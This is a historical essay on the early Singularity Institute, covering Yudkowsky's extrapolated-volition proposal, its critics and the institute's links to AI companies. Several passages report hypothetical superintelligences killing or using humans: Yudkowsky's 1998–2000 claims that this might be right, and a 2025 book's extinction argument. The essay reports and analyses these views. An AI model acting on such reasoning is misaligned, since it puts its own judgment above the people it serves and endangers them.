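- **They had grown up farther together.** People develop by dealing with one another, so the AI should not model each of them alone in a padded cell.

The AI would extrapolate the volition of all of humanity and act where the results agree. Yudkowsky did not want people to treat each other this way. He wrote that no one should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition while Fred protests, because humans extrapolate badly and like to interfere.

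He described the uncertainty in each person's volition with three terms. "Spread" means that the result is unpredictable. "Muddle" means that it contradicts itself, as when someone will complain both with and without a banana. "Distance" measures how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. A strong, clear preference of 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one of 60%. The AI would also need much less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. An 80% chance that our incomprehensible future selves will prize cheesecake is a poor reason to fill people's lives with it now, but probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes that exist. If the whole calculation became too chaotic, the young AI should call a programmer, pause or shut down rather than guess.

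All this was only what he called an "initial dynamic", a starting procedure whose main task is to find out what humanity would want in its place. After two days he realized that his rules about agreement might make the procedure too hard to replace, so he no longer considered them essential. He had not quite abandoned his old hope of moral truth. If some moral argument would convince every human who heard it with an open mind, the AI would find it and follow it, but he no longer expected this to happen.

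### Who gets a say

Yudkowsky thought the proposal was fair because people who disagreed completely could accept it. He imagined al-Qaeda programmers who were careful enough to solve the technical problems and afraid of ruining the future of Islam. They ask what advice they would give an atheist American Jew in their position. Telling him to follow the Qur'an is useless, since he would refuse. The best they can do is tell him to extrapolate everyone's volition, so they should do the same. The example works for people who fear they may be wrong, but a programmer who is certain of his cause would see no reason to ask the question.

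Yudkowsky printed some of the objections readers had raised, along with his answers. Christian Rovner, the Institute's volunteer coordinator, disliked the idea that a majority could overrule inalienable rights. In the worst case Yudkowsky had described, 80% of extrapolated humanity would turn out to be selfish and might vote to let anyone with a computer create conscious beings and torture them. He accepted this as "a real possibility", but replied that an AI can learn of inalienable rights only from people who believe in them, and that if he wrote down ten, he would get at least three wrong. He also argued that a programmer who imposed his own list would be taking over the world.

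Yudkowsky also considered satisfying each person's volition separately. He rejected this as a starting point because it could not be undone. A collective procedure can decide to leave individuals alone, but separate individuals have no way to revise the rules about how they interact or who counts as an individual, so those rules would have to be perfect at the first attempt. The argument is strong, but his own starting point also fixes who counts. It includes all living humans and lets them decide later whether to admit chimpanzees. Pearce, who also wanted to end animal suffering, could object that the beings with the most to lose would have no part in that decision.

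Samantha Atkins asked whether a few wise people might have a much better vision than the majority. Yudkowsky answered that the AI could recognise wisdom only by starting from people's judgement of it. He added that if the best people were not good enough, the AI might as well extrapolate everybody.

He could not show that humanity's wishes would agree. He hoped that more knowledge would remove many disagreements, and he observed that hatreds cancel out, since each side hates the other, while the wishes of people like Gandhi and Martin Luther King add up. The process was supposed to fail safely if humanity's wishes did not agree. He had no answer yet to the worry that an accurate enough model of a person might itself be a conscious person, and he told readers to ask again in a year.

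As a final safeguard, Yudkowsky considered a "Last Judge" who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. A veto gives less power than detailed control, but still a great deal, and the judge might use it badly. For example, an American of 1800 who saw the America of 2000 would have been horrified by some of its best features. Yudkowsky would allow the programmers about three attempts with different procedures, because more would amount to choosing the future that suited them.

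In his 2000 plan, Yudkowsky had wanted the person who knew most about the AI to decide how to program it. He still wanted engineers to build the procedure, but now he wanted them to have no more influence on its results than anyone else. This gave them less authority than before, although the rest of humanity would still have no say in whether they should start.

### A director, a donor and a summit

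In March 2004 the Institute announced the appointment of Tyler Emerson, who had a background in charity management and fundraising, as executive director. Michael Anissimov, a volunteer for two years, became its advocacy director in April. On 2 February 2005 the Institute moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area, and that year it gave talks on AI and existential risk at Stanford University and elsewhere. Yudkowsky wrote chapters for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Bostrom and Milan Ćirković published in 2008.

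The Silicon Valley money that Yudkowsky had hoped for in 2000 began to arrive. From 20 December 2005 to 19 February 2006, the investor Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, matched donations up to $100,000. If donors used the whole offer, the Institute received $200,000, within the range the Plan had given for its first small team of full-time developers. Thiel joined the board of advisors on 13 February and remained a donor for many years.

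On 13 May 2006 the Institute held the first Singularity Summit, a one-day public conference at Stanford where scientists, entrepreneurs and futurists discussed the Singularity. Six years earlier, Yudkowsky had thought it might be best if the Singularity never became a public issue.

### When the mission changed

A common summary of this history is that the Institute tried to accelerate AI until 2005 and then turned to its risks. Another version appears in the 2011 copy of an encyclopedia article, *Singularity Institute*, according to which the founders set out to develop safe AI software and to raise awareness of the dangers and benefits. The Institute's own statements do not fully support either account:

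| When the text was written | Text | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| April 2001 | Announcement carried by the Foresight Institute | "To directly implement the Singularity", with Friendly AI as a current subject |
| After the end of each year | Tax forms for 2000–2006 | To create a Friendly, self-improving AI |
| 2004 | The Institute's website | To create the Singularity |
| May 2007 | New mission statement | To develop "safe, stable, and self-modifying" artificial general intelligence |

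The Plan is better evidence than the tax forms of what the Institute wanted at its founding in July 2000. The tax forms do not settle the question, because Yudkowsky had already changed his mind about default goals by the time the Institute could complete the first one. The Plan put speed first, so the common summary is right on that point.

The 2005 date is much harder to defend. Yudkowsky was working on Friendly AI by September 2000, published a long design for it in 2001, and by about 2003 had decided he was not ready to build anything. The main event of 2005 was the move to California. It brought new donors and audiences, which may be why people remember it as the turning point.

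In 2004 Yudkowsky wrote *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, which is about what a superintelligence should do once somebody has made it safe. The website's wording from that year therefore does not show that the Institute was still careless about risk. The Institute described creating the Singularity and making it Friendly as a single project, and its grants also grouped the two together. According to *SIAI* (2011), an outsider's review of the tax forms, the Institute paid Yudkowsky in 2002, 2003 and 2004 for work "of unique relevance and value" to the Singularity, to AI or to Friendly AI.

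Despite these changes, the Institute still aimed to build an AI. Its mission in 2007 was to develop one that could modify itself, though the AI now also had to be "safe" and "stable". That September the Institute made Goertzel its director of research, and in 2008 it supported the launch of his open-source AI project, OpenCog. It was only in 2010 that the Institute added an aim it could pursue without building an AI, to "otherwise improve the probability of humanity surviving future technological advances".

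## 2008–2026: how participants, historians and critics have judged the early years

In 2010 the Institute widened its aim to helping humanity survive new technology. This made its name harder to explain, because many people took the Singularity for a promise of rapid progress. The Institute dropped the word "Singularity" from its name in 2013.

Some critics see the Singularity Institute's early years as part of a single ideology that runs from the Extropians to today's AI companies, while Yudkowsky sees in them a nearly fatal mistake that he corrected. The journalist Keach Hagey argues in her 2025 biography of Sam Altman, *The Optimist*, that the Institute's link with Peter Thiel helped start the companies it later opposed.

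### Why the Institute gave up the word

The 2013 essay *The Singularity Wars* explains the change from the viewpoint of someone who had followed the Institute since 2005. The word "Singularity" had three major meanings by then. Yudkowsky preferred the intelligence explosion, in which minds improve themselves, while Ray Kurzweil preferred accelerating change, in which technology as a whole advances exponentially.

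The two meanings lead people to expect different things. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, a chapter of *More Everything Forever*, Becker (2025) quotes Kurzweil's forecast that by 2045 people will multiply their intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines. Kurzweil expects the resulting minds to have "great respect for their biological heritage". The Institute had argued since 2001 that an AI would respect people only if somebody designed it to. Readers who came to the Institute through Kurzweil's books might therefore already hold the belief it was trying to correct.

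For a few years the two camps worked together. Kurzweil helped launch the Singularity Summit in 2006, and the Institute counted him as a board member until 2010. A commenter who had looked at the board's minutes reported that, because of a misunderstanding, Kurzweil did not know he was on the board for most of that time. In 2008 he co-founded Singularity University, which taught people about next-generation technology. Its graduates would say they had been "at Singularity" the week before. Speakers at the Summit talked about whatever interested them, and one supporter found it bizarre that the Institute let people who disagreed with it speak there.

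The organisations settled the matter when Singularity University bought the Summit and the "Singularity" brand, and the Institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The new name also left out "artificial intelligence", a term software companies had avoided since the field's disappointments of the early 1990s.

The renaming is weak evidence of a change of mind, since the Institute's aims had changed years earlier and the main reason given in the essay is confusion. The readers' comments are better evidence of what was still unsettled in 2013. One reader noted that MIRI was far from having a team of programmers. Another asked whether MIRI meant to build a Friendly AI before anyone built an unfriendly one, or to persuade the world to slow down.

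The word "singularity" has come back into use in the AI industry. In June 2026 the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) reported a talk by Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI company DeepMind. He said that people would look back in ten years and realise they had been standing in the "foothills of the singularity".

### The comparison with eugenics

Critics also went on using the word. In 2023, as Jacobin (2025) reports, the philosopher Émile Torres and the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru coined the acronym TESCREAL for a group of ideologies. The first three letters stand for transhumanism, extropianism and singularitarianism. The others stand for:

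- cosmism, which hopes that humanity will spread through space and create new kinds of mind
- rationalism, the community Yudkowsky founded to help people reason better
- effective altruism, which uses evidence to look for the ways of doing the most good
- longtermism, which gives great weight to how present actions affect the distant future.

According to Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, they coined the term while Torres was editing a series of articles on eugenics in the twenty-first century. The comparison with eugenics was therefore part of the idea from the start.

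Gebru and Torres set out the full argument in a 2024 paper for the journal *First Monday*. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, summarises it in three claims:

1. The values behind the effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) come largely from the Anglo-American eugenics of the twentieth century.
2. Racism, sexism, ableism and other attitudes of the eugenicists are still widespread among people who want to build AGI.
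3. These people build systems that harm marginalised groups and concentrate power, and they use the language of safety and benefit to humanity to avoid accountability.

According to a summary by Jaiswal (2025) in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, the paper distinguishes two waves of eugenics. The first tried to control who had children. The second relies on new technology and individual choice, and the paper counts transhumanism as part of it. Transhumanism also has a direct historical link to eugenics through the biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s and was a leading member of the British Eugenics Society.

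Intellectual ancestry alone is weak evidence of what people believe. Eugenicists also founded much of modern statistics, and a statistician need not share their views. The argument is stronger if the Singularitarians themselves thought like eugenicists, and one can check this in their documents.

Some passages support the comparison. In the 1990s Yudkowsky ranked minds by intelligence and wrote as if a more intelligent mind were better placed to decide what matters. In 1996 he offered instructions for producing people with special mental abilities, and in his Plan of 2000 he looked forward to people with brains modified in childhood. He admitted people to his mailing list partly for their intelligence, and he told Hibbard that there was no divine right of democracy.

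However, eugenicists judged who should have descendants, and Yudkowsky did not propose to control who had children. He hoped to offer the same endless growth to everyone, and someone with little ability or education would have gained the most. The Singularitarian Principles excluded anyone who wanted the Singularity for a select group. "Algernon's Law" also warned that simple ways of improving the human mind carry hidden costs.

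The promise to include everyone is not a complete defence, since many eugenicists also believed they were working for the good of humanity. It answers the charge that the group wanted to benefit only superior people, but not the charge about power, because the intended beneficiaries had no say in whether anyone should build the machine.

Torres later argued in Jacobin that many leaders in Silicon Valley want superintelligent digital beings to replace biological humans, a view Torres calls a preference for human extinction. This criticism fits Yudkowsky's views from 1998 to 2000 much better than the comparison with eugenics does. He wrote then that a Singularity that killed everyone might still be a goal, and that superintelligences might be right to use people for spare atoms. But those passages do not represent the views of the whole movement, or of Yudkowsky after he changed his mind.

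### Shared premises and separate beliefs

James Hughes, the sociologist who had written critically about the Extropians' politics, and Eli Sennesh, a researcher at Vanderbilt University, wrote one reply, "Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL", and discussed it in an interview on the political podcast Bungacast (2025). They argue that the acronym turns a complicated set of philosophies into a single conspiracy of Silicon Valley elites. They want a left-wing futurism that would correct these philosophies' flaws and keep the hope of liberation through technology.

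Hughes is a good witness because he had opposed the libertarians among the transhumanists. But "conspiracy" overstates what Gebru and Torres claim, since people can share ideas, friends and donors without conspiring. The groups obviously overlap, and almost every letter of the acronym applies to Yudkowsky or Bostrom.

The writer Ozy Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, more usefully distinguishes people's beliefs from the premises of their arguments. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that people who delay it will have blood on their hands. Yet both assume that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange, that AI will largely determine it, and that minds descended from humanity should spread to the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who disagree about nearly everything except liberal democracy.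 The acronym can help an outsider notice such shared premises, but it misleads when a critic assumes that anyone who holds one of the seven beliefs holds them all.

The early documents support Brennan on this point. They show serious disagreements among people who read the same mailing lists. Max More wanted to become something better and had no interest in being superseded by it. Pearce wanted to use biotechnology to end the suffering of animals. Bostrom thought an AI's makers should choose its values, at a time when Yudkowsky thought they should not.

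The S in the acronym has also changed its meaning. Brennan defines singularitarianism as the belief that humans will create a superhuman intelligence in the medium term. Yudkowsky's stricter definition of 2000 covered only people willing to help bring it about. Critics who use the broader meaning are talking about many more people than the small group who called themselves Singularitarians.

Brennan is less convincing about the role of philosophy. Torres fears that people who expect paradise will accept any means of reaching it, including harm to people alive today. Brennan replies that the real disagreement between Torres and the longtermists is about facts, such as how soon AI might drive humanity extinct. That may be true of many longtermists now, but in 2000 the main issue for Yudkowsky was what was worth dying for. He was ready to accept everyone's death because he believed a superintelligence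 might have correct goals that humans lacked, and no forecast could have settled whether he was right.

### Becker and the promise of salvation

Becker's explanation emphasizes hope more than eugenics. He describes what he calls the ideology of technological salvation, which treats every political, economic and social problem as one a sufficiently powerful computer could solve. Its believers look forward to total control over nature and, above all, the end of death. His main example is Kurzweil, who plans to recreate his father, who died at 57, from 50 boxes of belongings, DNA from the grave and other people's memories.

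Yudkowsky's Principles fit much of this description. He said a single event, the Singularity, would end child abuse, poverty, old age and torture, and Worley advised people to leave every other technology until after it. The "Sysop" of 2001 would have made murder physically impossible. All these proposals turn political questions about who should have power into questions of programming.

The fear of death explains the early Yudkowsky less well. He wanted to keep his grandparents alive, but in 1998 he said he was willing to accept a painful death for himself and everyone he loved. His deepest reason for building a superintelligence was to learn what was right. Becker also criticises Kurzweil for treating technology as if its course were fixed, because nobody then has to take responsibility for it. Yudkowsky did argue that somebody would eventually build a superintelligence, whatever safeguards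 existed. But he also defined a Singularitarian by a willingness to act, and he presented his Plan as a proposal for changing the future.

Brennan also answers the comparison with religion, arguing that atheists have looked for purpose in improving this world since at least the *Humanist Manifesto* of 1933 and that there is nothing sinister about doing so. The likeness to religion is also weak evidence about whether the Singularitarians' predictions were true. Judging the predictions requires examining their technical assumptions, and Becker offers evidence on two of them.

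The first is the speed of progress in computing. In 1998 Hanson had asked whether anyone had figures on how many researchers it took to keep hardware improving. Becker cites some from a 2020 study by economists at Stanford and MIT. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip rose by a factor of about two million, or 21 doublings. To maintain that constant rate, the industry had to increase its research effort eighteenfold. Becker concludes that Moore's Law is an example of diminishing returns.

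He is right, but returns that diminish this slowly would not have prevented Yudkowsky's explosion. An eighteenfold rise over 21 doublings means that each doubling took about

18^(1/21) = 1.15

times as much research as the one before. In Yudkowsky's doubling calculation, that factor lengthens the total time from four years to 4 / (2 − 1.15) = 4.7 years. It would have to reach 2 to prevent the explosion.

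The result assumes that only thinking limits progress, so Becker's point about physical limits is a stronger objection. Silicon atoms are about 0.2 nanometres across, and the smallest transistors are already about 0.3 nanometres. Once AIs could no longer shrink transistors, they would need another kind of hardware or better programs for the hardware they had. Becker also cites a 2022 study in which exponential increases in computing power produced only linear improvements in weather forecasting, protein folding, chess and Go. In such fields, even a sudden jump in hardware would bring much smaller gains in ability.

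Becker's second target is molecular nanotechnology, which had been the Institute's main reason for haste. Fraser Stoddart, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on molecular machines, told him in an interview that copying gears and levers at the molecular scale makes no sense, because molecules behave in completely different ways. *The enduring appeal of superintelligence, superabundance, and eternal life*, a review of Becker's book, finds that there has been "close to zero progress" towards Drexler's version since 2005. The reviewer, who also wrote *Against Transhumanism*, still gives Drexler credit for seeing early that living cells prove complex machines of that size are possible. If nanotechnological war was never close, the Institute's founders had far more time than they thought.

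Reviewers have mostly praised Becker's book, though one collected in Book Marks' *More Everything Forever* asked whether he sometimes goes too far, since many technologists are less careless than he suggests. The political scientist Henry Farrell (2025), in *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*, compares the dream of AI to the alchemists' search for eternal life but does not think the dreamers are stupid.

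### From hurrying to halting

Yudkowsky now wants to prevent anyone from building a superintelligence, which all these critics have to account for. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, argue that a superintelligence built with methods at all like today's would kill everyone on Earth. They call for an international agreement to stop its development. According to Brennan, Yudkowsky has also supported a treaty that would allow military strikes on countries that develop such AI, even if they have nuclear weapons.

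This completely reverses the policy he defended in 2000, when he opposed bans on any dangerous new technology because he thought they would leave the work to rogue states and terrorists. That objection applies just as much to the treaty he supports now, and the threat of force is meant to address it. The correspondent who pointed to the limits on nuclear weapons in 1999 was closer to his present view than he was at the time.

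His change of mind about the risk explains most of the change in policy. In 2000 he expected a superintelligence to be highly ethical, so he thought a ban would delay something good and make a war more likely. Once he thought a hurried AI would almost certainly go wrong, he had no reason to want one first.

Interpreting this history as a break with the past relies heavily on Yudkowsky's own account, which he first gave at length in 2008. He describes making an error and correcting it, which presents him as the person who understood the danger best because he had once been part of it. His account therefore needs checking. The messages from 2000 to 2003 confirm its main points but show a slower change than he remembered. It also describes only his own change of mind, which not everyone at the Institute shared. Ben Goertzel, for example, became its director of research in 2007 and kept trying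 to build a thinking machine.

Yudkowsky also kept most of his hopes after the break. Farrell notes that Becker's book opens with Yudkowsky's ambitions for humanity, which include perfect health and immortality. He hopes for a future in which anything worse than mansions with robot servants for everyone would count as too modest, and he still expects a "glorious transhumanist future" if people get AI right. Becker is right to see continuity, but it is in Yudkowsky's ultimate goals rather than in what he thinks people should do now.

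Torres also wants the AI companies to stop. Brennan reports that Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, and would like to slow or end technological innovation in general. Yudkowsky and Torres therefore agree on the most urgent policy question but disagree about almost everything else, including whether a transhumanist future would be worth having.

### Thiel, DeepMind and the companies that followed

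The companies that Yudkowsky wants to stop may owe something to the Institute. This is the core of Hagey's argument, and the chain of events behind it runs as follows:

1. From late 2005 Peter Thiel gave money to the Institute, and he later helped to pay for its annual Summit.
2. Hassabis met Thiel through the Summit and won his backing for DeepMind, according to LittleSis, a database of connections between powerful people. Hassabis founded the company in 2010 with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman.
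3. Google bought DeepMind in 2014.
4. The next year Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit. Farrell writes that its founders did not trust commercial interests to get AGI right.
5. Several of OpenAI's staff later left to found Anthropic, which was supposed to take the risks more seriously.

The second step matters most for the Institute because it connects the rest of the chain to the Summit. It shows that the Institute brought together an investor and a founder who wanted to build AGI, though the two might have met elsewhere, or Hassabis might have found other money.

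The evidence is mixed on how much the Institute influenced the investment. Shortform (2026) summarises an interview with Sebastian Mallaby, Hassabis's biographer, who says that Luke Nosek championed the investment at Founders Fund, Thiel's venture capital firm. Thiel encouraged his partners to back unlikely ideas and left them free to do so. The decision therefore did not depend only on what Thiel had learned from the Institute. But Mallaby also says that most people then regarded AI as a dead end. If so, DeepMind would have had few other potential investors, and a single introduction could have made a large difference.

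In his Plan, Yudkowsky proposed judging an action by how much it changes the probability of each possible future. By that standard, the Institute's responsibility depends on how likely DeepMind was to find backers anyway, and on how soon someone else would have built similar systems. Nobody has good figures for either. If another company would have done the same work two years later, the Summit mainly changed who did it and when.

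Thiel made his first gifts after Yudkowsky had decided that he was not ready to build an AI, and the Summit began after that. Neither the Institute's 2000 plan to build a superintelligence as fast as possible nor its designs for a seed AI played a part in this chain of events. If the Institute sped up the development of AI, it did so by accident, through publicity, during the years when it was becoming more cautious.

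Ideas may have mattered more than the introduction. Legg knew Yudkowsky's arguments well, and in 2008 he had replied that researchers who insisted on solving safety first would lose to those who did not. Anyone who accepts this has a reason to join the race and try to run it more safely. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic gave similar reasons, and the Plan of 2000 had used the same logic when it urged well-meaning people to finish their superintelligence before others finished a weapon.

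Farrell considers a broader version of this claim. The sociologist Max Weber thought that Calvinists' fear of damnation made them work and save, which helped create modern capitalism. Farrell writes that perhaps dreams of eternal life similarly persuaded people to pay for AI models that would otherwise have seemed too speculative and expensive, but he adds, "Perhaps not." His doubt is fair on the present evidence, because the same companies also had ordinary commercial reasons to invest once their models began to work.

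Thiel has since turned against Yudkowsky, whom he once supported. Gizmodo quotes recordings of a September 2025 lecture in which Thiel said that the Antichrist of the twenty-first century would be someone who wants to stop all science, "someone like Greta or Eliezer", meaning the climate activist Greta Thunberg and Yudkowsky. When Yudkowsky planned the Institute's finances in 2000, he feared that a donor and the people he pays might want opposite things.

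### What participants remember and what archives can check

In December 2024, Max More asked in his online newsletter, *Extropic Thoughts*, how the future that had excited him in 1980 had turned out. He began a series on the Singularity in June 2025 with "Putting Brakes on the Singularity" and continued it in August with "The Non-Singular Singularity". Both titles are in keeping with his 1998 doubts about a sudden leap to superintelligence. He has also defended transhumanism against journalists who, in his view, misrepresent it.

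*Against Transhumanism* gives an outsider's account of a Foresight Institute weekend in San Francisco in 2005. The outsider had gone to argue that nanotechnology should be more like biology. People received him cordially, but he felt uncomfortable among so many who shared a belief he did not hold. The participants included amateur enthusiasts, dot-com millionaires, senior figures from the defence industry and the odd congressman. His account suggests that the ideas already had some powerful listeners while the Singularity Institute was still very small. But he wrote it twenty years later, after some of the richest people in the world had taken up similar ideas, and this may have affected which guests he remembered.

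Historians can now check such memories against a searchable archive of the Extropians list. The archive originally held about 130,000 messages, written by about 2,000 people over roughly eight years. Its makers later added messages from the list's successor, bringing the total to about 256,000 over twenty years. Readers can follow a whole thread or find messages by author or subject.

This makes it possible to date changes of mind more precisely than participants can remember them. A message from September 2000, for example, shows that Yudkowsky had already accepted default goals for an AI. The archive also contains forecasts that people can now score, including 1995 estimates by Drexler, Nick Szabo and five other Extropians of when people would have indefinite lifespans.

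It could also improve the argument about eugenics. Critics and defenders have both relied mainly on well-known texts by a few authors. A historian could instead read every thread about heredity, intelligence and reproduction, count how many people defended discriminatory views and how many objected, and check whether those people later worked on AI. The result would still describe only those who posted, and with an average of about 65 messages per author, a few active members could easily dominate the record.

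Other gaps are harder to fill. One widely used copy of the old list ends about a year and a half before its successor's archive begins. Yudkowsky chose who could join the separate Singularitarian list, so the public Extropians archive is a poor substitute for what the Singularitarian list's members told one another. No mailing list recorded what Hassabis and Thiel said when they met.
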